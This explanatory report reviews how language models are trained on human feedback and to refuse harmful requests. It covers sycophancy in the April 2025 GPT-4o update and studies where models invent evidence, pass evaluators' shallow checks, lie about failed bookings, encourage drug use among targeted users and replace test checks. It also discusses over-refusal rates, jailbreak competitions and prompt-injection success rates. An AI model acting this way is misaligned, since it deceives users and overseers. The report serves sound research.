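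OpenAI illustrates the result with a request, written in a simple letter-substitution code, for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website so that the police can't find the user. OpenAI's o1 model decoded the text in its reasoning, noted that the user seemed to be trying to trick it, went through the policy on helping people break the law, and refused. In OpenAI's tests, o1 was better than GPT-4o and leading rival models at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless questions that sounded dangerous. But o1 also reasoned before answering and GPT-4o did not, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of learning the policy from the effect of reasoning.

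One model can write the training examples that another learns from. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) covers a version in which a stronger reasoning model, the teacher, is used to train a weaker one. Developers without a strong reasoning model of their own can use this method if they have access to somebody else's. The choice of teacher affects the quality of the examples, since larger teachers behaved more safely on the training prompts.

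### Rewards for checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as running code against its tests. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If the developer keeps the same penalty with β at 0.5, the ideal solution would raise a model's accuracy from 10% to 45%. But if the model never finds a correct answer during training, every attempt gets the same reward and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

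Automated checks cost little to run, and unlike human ratings, they aren't affected by fatigue or a confident tone. They can be incomplete, though, so code may pass every test and still fail in use. The larger limitation is that they can't measure most of what people mean by good behaviour. No program can confirm that a reply to a bereaved person was kind, or that a model was right to stay out of a family quarrel. Training on automated checks therefore mainly makes models more capable. It contributes to safety indirectly, because a model that reasons well can also apply a written policy to a difficult case.

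### What developers report using

Developers now combine these methods. OpenAI used deliberative alignment for its o-series reasoning models, which it began releasing in 2024. The 2026 Report describes a related practice at the Chinese company DeepSeek, which fine-tuned its V3 model on the written reasoning of another model, R1, reportedly for about $10,000. Training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs in this way is called distillation.

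OpenAI's more recent documents emphasise reinforcement learning and written policies. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data. It says that reinforcement learning teaches the models to reason, which helps them follow the company's policies. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) adds that the model trains on a large and varied set of examples that apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, to real situations. Training also penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they come up in other tasks.

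The training sections of these two cards don't mention RLHF by name or specify what the reward is based on. It could be people's preferences, the judgments of an AI grader applying a policy, automatic checks, or a mixture. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the behaviour of OpenAI's latest models comes from the procedure that Ouyang and colleagues described.

People still contribute, though often in a different role. In 2022, contractors wrote all the demonstrations. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure that follows a European Union format, lists data that experienced professionals created to represent real office work, as well as conversations from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. OpenAI also used synthetic data from its earlier models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and from specialised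 models that can generate examples for instruction following, reasoning and safety.

Combining training methods makes it hard to tell which one works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But it attributes the better alignment to changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. The figure is therefore evidence about the combined effect of these changes and can't show what human feedback contributed.

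Training is also not always the quickest way to fix a problem. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reported that some replies to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had become worse. The company largely addressed this by changing the standing instructions the model receives on claude.ai, and left correcting it through training to future models.

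## What goes wrong when the human feedback is flawed?

Training on human feedback teaches a model to produce what people approve of, but developers want a model that benefits people. The 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report both treat approval as a flawed proxy (a measurable stand-in) for benefit, which is hard to measure.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. The first is what the developer really wants, such as a correct answer, which careful experts with no time limit could establish. The second is what ordinary evaluators approve of in the few minutes they have. The third is the reward model's score, the only one that training raises directly. A model can therefore earn a high score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes about what evaluators approve of, and people can usually see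 that the resulting output is bad. It can also exploit the evaluators' own mistakes, and then they can't see that the output is bad.

### Four ways approval can mislead

The 2026 Report illustrates the problem with four invented exchanges. In the first, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about a giraffe, and the model only praises it. A haiku traditionally has lines of five, seven and five syllables, but the model doesn't mention that the last line of this one has six. This is sycophancy, and the user may well reward it with a thumbs-up.

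In the second exchange, someone asks about key weaknesses in national strategies for responding to biological threats. Emergency planners need to know this, but an attacker would also find it useful. More careful rating wouldn't solve the problem, because the rater sees only the text and can't tell who will use the answer.

The third concerns a 75-year-old woman with high blood pressure, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. The user asks whether she should take warfarin, a blood thinner. Her irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke, which is a reason to prescribe the drug, but her kidney disease and falls make internal bleeding more likely. Even an experienced doctor would need time to check the model's reply, and a rater with no medical training can judge little more than whether it sounds competent.

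The fourth is the question from the user whose family disagrees about euthanasia. The model's reply gives only arguments in favour.

These problems need different remedies. Better raters with more time could help with the haiku and warfarin problems. The biological question needs a policy on risky topics, or information about the user. The family's question needs a decision about whose view counts.

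### How optimisation enlarges a small flaw

Even small inaccuracies in a reward model matter, because training searches for the answers with the highest scores, and those include a disproportionate number that the reward model has overrated. If this search goes too far, which is called over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using human raters would have required a huge number of ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead and called its score the "gold" score. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. Then they trained a language model to score highly on one of the smaller reward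 models and tracked both that score and the gold score.

The smaller model's score went on rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which developers penalise in ordinary RLHF. α reflects the early gains, and β reflects the strength of over-optimisation. This β is unrelated to the one that sets the size of the KL penalty. The untrained model scores 0. The formula probably doesn't hold very close to the start, but it fits the rest of the curve well.

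The table uses made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.5, to show the shape.

| Distance from start (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

At a distance of 10, the model is worse than it was before training, even though its score from the smaller reward model is higher than ever. Whatever the constants are, the formula implies that the model loses all its gains once it is about 2.7 times as far from its starting point as it was at the peak.

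The researchers found a similar curve, with a slightly different formula, for a method that needs no reinforcement learning. The language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the best. They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well when they tested it on up to 60,000.

The fall in quality requires errors that are more extreme or more systematic than ordinary random noise. If the reward model's score were true quality plus independent noise, both following a bell curve with the same spread, half of any gain in the score would be real, so quality would still rise, only more slowly than the score. Length is a likely source of systematic error, since longer answers are often better, but only up to a point. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier model that was trained on a reward learned from Stack Exchange upvotes and ended up writing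 long answers of lower quality.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model of any size was barely better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, although this may depend on the training settings.

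Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, which train directly on comparisons. It measured the quality of answers by GPT-4's verdicts. The formula that describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for answer length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse, perhaps because a model that can no longer gain from one bias exploits others.

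This evidence has two gaps. The gold score came from a reward model, so the curve shows how far a copy departs from that model but leaves out the mistakes that human raters make. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of feedback but found no explicit law for its effect. Such a law would help developers decide how many ratings to buy.

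### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind in a real product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

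OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

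The update had also done well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the positive results. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

This case is good evidence that training on approval can noticeably worsen a widely used product. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up signal specifically, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of how sycophantic the model had become.

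OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over problems such as deception and hallucination, even when trials with users look good. It has since added a reward signal to post-training that targets sycophancy directly, according to a document cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026). That seems a sensible correction, but this reward is also a proxy, only as good as the measure of sycophancy behind it.

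### What the measurements of sycophancy cover

Researchers now use the term "sycophancy" for several behaviours. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews the main efforts to measure them. In early work, Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user seemed to prefer. Sharma and colleagues then tested five AI assistants to see whether they echoed users' opinions, gave way on questions of fact and copied users' mistakes. A newer test, SYCON Bench, applies pressure throughout a conversation and measures how soon a model changes its position.

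Other tests cover situations where there is no correct answer for the model to abandon. One of them, ELEPHANT, measures how far a model goes to protect a user's self-image. Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems giving advice about personal relationships endorsed users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in *Science* in March 2026 that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act for the good of others and more dependent on the AI (cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, 2026). If dependent users also give high ratings, a model's ratings could rise even as it benefits users less. A *Nature* article from April 2026, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, so developers who want a friendly model may cause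 sycophancy unintentionally.

Human feedback may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much was already present in the pre-training data. The GPT-4o case shows that post-training can increase sycophancy, but not where it started. These tests also don't show a single trend across the industry, since a model might stick to the facts under pressure and still praise a terrible decision.

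### When evaluators can't see the errors

The 2025 Report also warned that training for approval can make a model's mistakes harder to find, and its main evidence was the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

They used two tasks. In the first, a model read a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, 34 on average. Both tasks had reliable answers, so the researchers could check the evaluators' judgments.

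The models were small, with 7 billion weights. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare the outputs of two models. For the programming task, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

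The evaluators were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, earned more for correct judgments, and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Each task used 250 questions.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs judged correct, before and after RLHF |
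|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

The models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but what they invented afterward was more convincing. In a question about open-access publishing, the trained model made up statistics, which an evaluator then cited as showing that the answer was right. Trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' checks. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test an evaluator tried. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's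 tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on outputs from before the training, and error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up. In the most useful check, the researchers trained models on actual correctness. These models became more accurate and their wrong answers fooled people far less often, so the problem was mainly the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

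The conditions favoured deception, because nobody can read 5,000 tokens properly in three minutes and the evaluators had to skim. But Wen and colleagues note that crowdworkers often spend only about a minute on a judgment when giving feedback. In the programming experiment, the training reward was an automatic imitation of human checking, so the result shows what happens when a model learns to satisfy shallow checks. Only the reading results test a reward learned from people. The study shows convincingly that RLHF can make small models more misleading on hard questions, but it can't show how often this happens in commercial products.

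The flawed code was also hard to detect. In earlier research, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, was almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to produce it. On the models in this study, a similar probe did little better than guessing. A method that detects deliberately trained flaws may therefore not detect flaws that arise by accident.

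One possible remedy is to collect more detailed human feedback, which improved oversight in research cited by the 2025 Report but took more time and effort. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators only had to say whether an output was correct, and the researchers suggest testing whether evaluators who give finer-grained judgments would be harder to fool. Another option is to give evaluators help from AI, which matters most when the model's knowledge exceeds their own.

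### Learning to exploit the supervisor

Everyday users often reveal a good deal about themselves to a chatbot, while paid raters mostly do not. Williams and colleagues studied how a model might use that information if a developer trained it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used language models to simulate the users because experiments on vulnerable people would have raised ethical problems. Starting with a version of Llama 3 that had already gone through safety training, they repeatedly collected ratings of its conversations and trained it on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones.

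In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs or steal, and rated it highly if it supported them, so the chatbot learned to support them. In other scenarios, the model left out the drawbacks of risky choices and agreed with political opinions, however extreme. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

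Most real users would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers ran the therapy scenario again with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them to use drugs, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no worse than before the training on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because such tests rarely include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

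The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the model from lying, but the model began talking users out of their trips instead, which is harder to detect.

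The main weakness of the study is that the researchers chose how the users would respond, so it shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. The result with 2% of users weakens this objection, since a popular product needs only a few such users for the effect to appear. The effect also appeared in another model family, Google's Gemma 2. Five months after the study came out, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update with its new thumbs-up signal. The harm from that update was much milder than in the study, but it went in the same direction.

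A model with enough access could bypass its supervisor and change its own reward, which researchers call reward tampering. The 2025 Report cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by Denison and colleagues, which describes a simulation where this happened. Williams and colleagues note that the study relied on a carefully designed series of training tasks, and that tampering was very rare even then. The study shows that a model can progress from flattery to tampering, but not that this is likely in ordinary training.

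Later experiments gave models a more explicit opportunity to cheat. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model can edit the code that marks its programs, and it cheats by replacing real checks with commands that always pass. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models in gridworlds, simple simulated environments with a visible reward and a hidden safety goal. Without any training on the task, the models scored well on the reward and poorly on the goal. This is partly to be expected because the goal was hidden, so the experiment is better evidence that a visible score can miss what matters than that models are inclined to cheat.

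### Why models guess

Flawed feedback can also make a model less likely to admit that it doesn't know something. People who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and reward models inherit that preference, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Automatic scoring can have the same effect.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students in an exam. If a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a student should always guess. They propose that tests should instead deduct points for mistakes and tell the model how many. To make answering worthwhile only when the model is more than t confident, the deduction should be t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50% requires a deduction of 1 point, and a threshold of 75% a deduction of 3. (The paper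 gives 2 for the latter, which doesn't match its own formula.)

The table shows the average score from answering. Saying "I don't know" always scores 0.

| Chance of being right | No deduction | 1 point off for a mistake | 3 points off for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

When a test doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, even a wild guess scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. Most tests work this way. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

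The scoring method can change which of two models ranks higher. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly everything and got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Ranking by accuracy puts the older model slightly ahead. If each right answer earned a point and each mistake lost one, the older model would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

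Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of many errors to pre-training rather than scoring, because some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training then influences whether the model guesses or admits ignorance, and human feedback has reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as common misconceptions. The argument about incentives is mathematically persuasive, but the paper doesn't measure how much of the guessing in today's models comes from the way tests are scored.

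Experiments that change the reward support it, though. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the full reward for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. Before this training, the model rarely declined to answer. Afterwards, it declined 55.2% of the questions on a test of factual knowledge, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On a harder science test, it declined 27.5%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. However, the total number of correct answers fell, by less than 15%.

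A model could collect a reward like this every time by never answering a question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the size of the reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The right size depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do, which is greater in a hospital than in a trivia game.

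### Whose preferences does the model learn?

Better feedback wouldn't resolve the family's disagreement about euthanasia, but RLHF gives each reply a single score, which can turn a modest majority into near unanimity.

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer one reply and 40% prefer another, and that the model initially gives each reply half the time. With a weak penalty for drifting from its initial behavior (β = 0.1), an optimally trained RLHF model gives the majority's reply 98% of the time. Only a much stronger penalty (β = 1) would reproduce the 60–40 split. The reward model also learns the same scores whether the 40% were careless about a question of fact or had thought hard about a question of values. Disagreement was common even among OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT.

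Pluralistic alignment methods also have problems. If a model is supposed to refuse controversial questions, for example, someone has to decide which questions are controversial, and people disagree about that too.

Following a group's median view works best when opinions lie along a scale, such as how blunt a model should be. It is harder to apply to the family's question, where the possible replies have no such order. A median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel or whether the answer affects them.

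Personalisation lets each user have a model that suits them. OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o episode that a single default personality can't capture every preference among 500 million people. But personalisation also makes it more dangerous to train a model for approval, because the model can learn what pleases one particular person. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. Their therapy chatbot was, in a sense, personalised in this way. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general. In the family's case, a personalised model might tell each relative that they were right, which would please them all but make agreement harder.

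A model can also set out the main positions and the reasons for them. That would probably help the family more than the one-sided reply in the 2026 Report's example. Someone still has to decide which positions to include and how much space to give each. The Report claims only that pluralistic techniques reduce how much models favour particular viewpoints.

Critics object that all such methods distract from the question of who holds power. A company can survey people in a hundred countries and still decide by itself which questions to ask, how to weigh the answers and whether to act on them. The methods don't settle who should make those decisions, but that doesn't make them useless. A model has to respond to the family somehow, and a default based on a broad sample of people is easier to defend than one based on a few dozen contractors. The methods would do harm if companies treated them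 as a substitute for giving outsiders a say. Users' ratings influenced OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-4o update, and their reactions influenced its decision to withdraw it within five days, but the company alone made both decisions.

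## How are models trained to refuse harmful requests, and how well does it hold?

Refusing harmful requests is one of the easier behaviours to specify. Raters may struggle to judge advice about warfarin, but nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't explain how to make a bomb. Training a model to do this reliably is much harder, because some requests sound more or less dangerous than they are, and some people will keep rephrasing a request until they get an answer.

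### Harmful requests and their look-alikes

In the simplest form of refusal training, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal and fine-tune the model to give those replies. They usually then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for refusing when company policy calls for it.

A model trained only on harmful requests paired with refusals could do well in training by refusing any request that contains an alarming word. Developers therefore add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program or which houseplants would poison a cat, and pair each with a helpful answer. With both kinds of example in the data, alarming words alone no longer predict the right reply, so the model has to learn to respond to something closer to what the person is asking for.

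Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and the measured rate depends heavily on which requests the tester chooses. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a study of defences against jailbreaks, used real ChatGPT queries with inappropriate ones already removed, which shows how often a defence would refuse ordinary users' harmless requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test, a set of 620 prompts related to dangerous biology that included harmless prompts resembling harmful ones. A model could refuse few everyday requests and still refuse many from virology students.

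When harmful requests are rare, even a low rate of over-refusal can mean that most refusals are mistakes. Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful, and that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it refuses 990 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about ten in every eleven refusals are mistakes. Raising the 99% to 99.9% would stop nine more harmful requests. If over-refusal also rose by a tenth of a percentage point, the model would refuse another 999 harmless ones.

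Developers face this trade-off in real products. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate requests.

### Giving the safe part of an answer

OpenAI used to train its models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan and colleagues at the company show how this can fail. They sent its o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was slightly blunter about the aim. An answer to either request would have been equally useful to an attacker.

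With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI switched to a method it calls safe-completion, which judges the answer instead of the question. Fine-tuning teaches the model to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the model's reply then gets a score for helpfulness (h) and another for safety (s), each between 0 and 1, and

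reward = h × s

The table uses made-up scores for a question that could serve both a student and an attacker.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation with one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General explanation and a safer alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation, and a model that refuses everything earns very little. If OpenAI added the scores, full instructions would earn 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

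OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing, which now depends on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to causing harm. For example, a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not instructions for stealing a car. If a user openly says they want to hurt someone, the model should refuse, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

To isolate the effect of the new method, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Each version gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The new version was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Outside reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new version's answers safe and 87% of the old version's.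 They found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and the old one 30%.

Unsafe answers also became less severe. On the biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point, general safety advice 2 and a concrete alternative 3, so the outside reviewers' preferences are better evidence. The experiment also used prompts from everyday traffic, so it provides little evidence about attackers who adapt to the model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work on safe answers that explain and redirect, and proposes a method that keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive.

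### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, human testers or other AI models search for inputs that get a harmful answer. The developer pairs each input with the response the model should have given and trains the model on the pairs. The search then repeats on the updated model. After release, outsiders search too, and the developer has to patch whatever they find.

The mathematical version of this idea comes from research on image recognition. Ordinary training chooses the weights that make the average loss small, where the loss measures how bad the model's response is. Adversarial training chooses the weights that minimise

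average over requests of [the largest loss over all allowed versions of the request]

Suppose a harmful request has three possible phrasings, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the model refuses.

| Model | Chance of refusing each phrasing | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9%, 99.9%, 70% | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| B | 85%, 85%, 85% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Ordinary training would select model A, and adversarial training would select model B. Someone who discovers the third phrasing gets through A 30% of the time and B only 15% of the time. But B is worse on the two phrasings most people would use, so training for the worst case can make a model less reliable at refusing in ordinary use.

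A developer can check three phrasings, but a real request has far too many to check. If ten different words were plausible at each position in a 50-word request, there would be 10^50 versions. A computer testing a trillion versions per second would need about 10^38 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Developers therefore use the worst input they have found in place of the true worst case. A weakness that nobody has found adds nothing to the loss, so training does not specifically correct it. So the method needs examples of failure, and a model can resist every known attack and still fail against a new one.

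Searching for more attacks helps, and the Second Key Update by Bengio and colleagues lists several new ways to produce them in bulk, including models trained to generate a wide variety. But finding more attacks cannot settle cases like the question about biothreat strategies, where the harm depends on the user.

### Training on internal states

Some newer methods instead search for weaknesses inside the network. A model processes a request by converting it into long lists of numbers. Unlike words, these numbers can be changed by tiny amounts, so an algorithm can calculate which small change would push the model hardest towards a harmful reply. In latent adversarial training, the developer applies that change and trains the model to behave well despite it. One such change may correspond to many phrasings that no tester has thought of.

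The approach's weakness is that the changes are artificial. Some may not correspond to any text a user could type, and a real attack may disturb the network more than the changes in training did. The Second Key Update cites one method that combines internal changes with attacks on the text, presumably to cover both.

Another technique, representation rerouting, trains the model to divert the internal patterns that lead to harmful output before they produce it. Peng and colleagues say it substantially improves robustness, but also note that attackers publicly broke it within hours of its release.

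### What the 95% figure measured

Peng and colleagues proposed that developers get better at reacting to attacks instead of trying to anticipate every one. According to the 2025 Report, their experimental system successfully defended against more than 95% of attacks after seeing one example of each kind.

Researchers used six attack methods on three models, including GPT-4o. For each method, they took one successful example and had a language model write a thousand variations on it. They then retrained an input filter on these variations and on harmless queries. Attacks of the same kind succeeded 99.6% less often, and attacks using a modified version of the method succeeded 93.6% less often. The researchers set the filter's threshold to keep refusals of harmless queries at about their original level.

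The 2025 Report discusses this result in its section on training models, although the experiment updated a filter and left the model unchanged. The result is good evidence that a developer can patch a filter quickly, but the experiment did not test whether a model can learn to refuse a new attack from one example. Patching the filter also depends on somebody noticing the first successful attack, which is easier in a public chat than in a private one.

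### 60,000 successful attacks

The best-known figure on attacks comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 leading models. Each model acted as an agent with simulated tools in one of 44 scenarios, such as shopping or handling medical records. An attack succeeded if it made the agent break one of the scenario's rules. AI judges gave the first verdict, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute could review appeals.

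The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The success rate was 12.7% when counted by session, in which a participant could try several times. Every model broke every type of rule at least once.

The 62,000 successes represent far fewer than 62,000 separate weaknesses. Prizes depended partly on how many successes a participant had, so people had good reason to reuse a trick that worked, and the researchers found templates that worked in many scenarios with only slight changes. Most of the rules also had little to do with dangerous knowledge. Agents broke them by leaking private data, for instance, or making forbidden purchases.

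Attacks that participants typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for attacks hidden in material the agent read while working, such as a web page or an email. With a hidden attack, the user may be innocent, and the model has to detect that an instruction comes from someone with no authority to give it. That is a different skill from recognising a harmful question, and refusal training in the narrow sense doesn't teach it.

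Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on less robust ones too, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. More capable models were not reliably safer. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the AI Security Institute calculated from the competition's data that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

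### What does "half the time in ten tries" mean?

Gray Swan turned the most effective attacks into a benchmark, which it later ran on 23 models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* published the results, and the Second Key Update drew on them for its statement that attackers succeed about half the time when given ten attempts. More exactly, about half of the forbidden behaviours occurred at least once within ten attempts.

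If each attempt independently had the same chance of success, p, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^10. This equals 50% when p = 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7%. So a model that resists about 93% of single attempts would still fail half the time against someone who tries ten times, and 99.9% of the time against someone who tries a hundred times.

The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful, though, and later data contradict it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that prompt injections against the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

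This is probably because some behaviours are much easier to obtain than others. Attackers obtain the easy ones within a few attempts and almost never obtain the rest. In the extreme case, if they obtained half the behaviours on the first attempt and never obtained the other half, the success rate would be 50% whether they made one attempt or a thousand. When difficulty varies between behaviours, the average chance of success per attempt is therefore higher than 6.7%, but repeated attempts help the attacker less.

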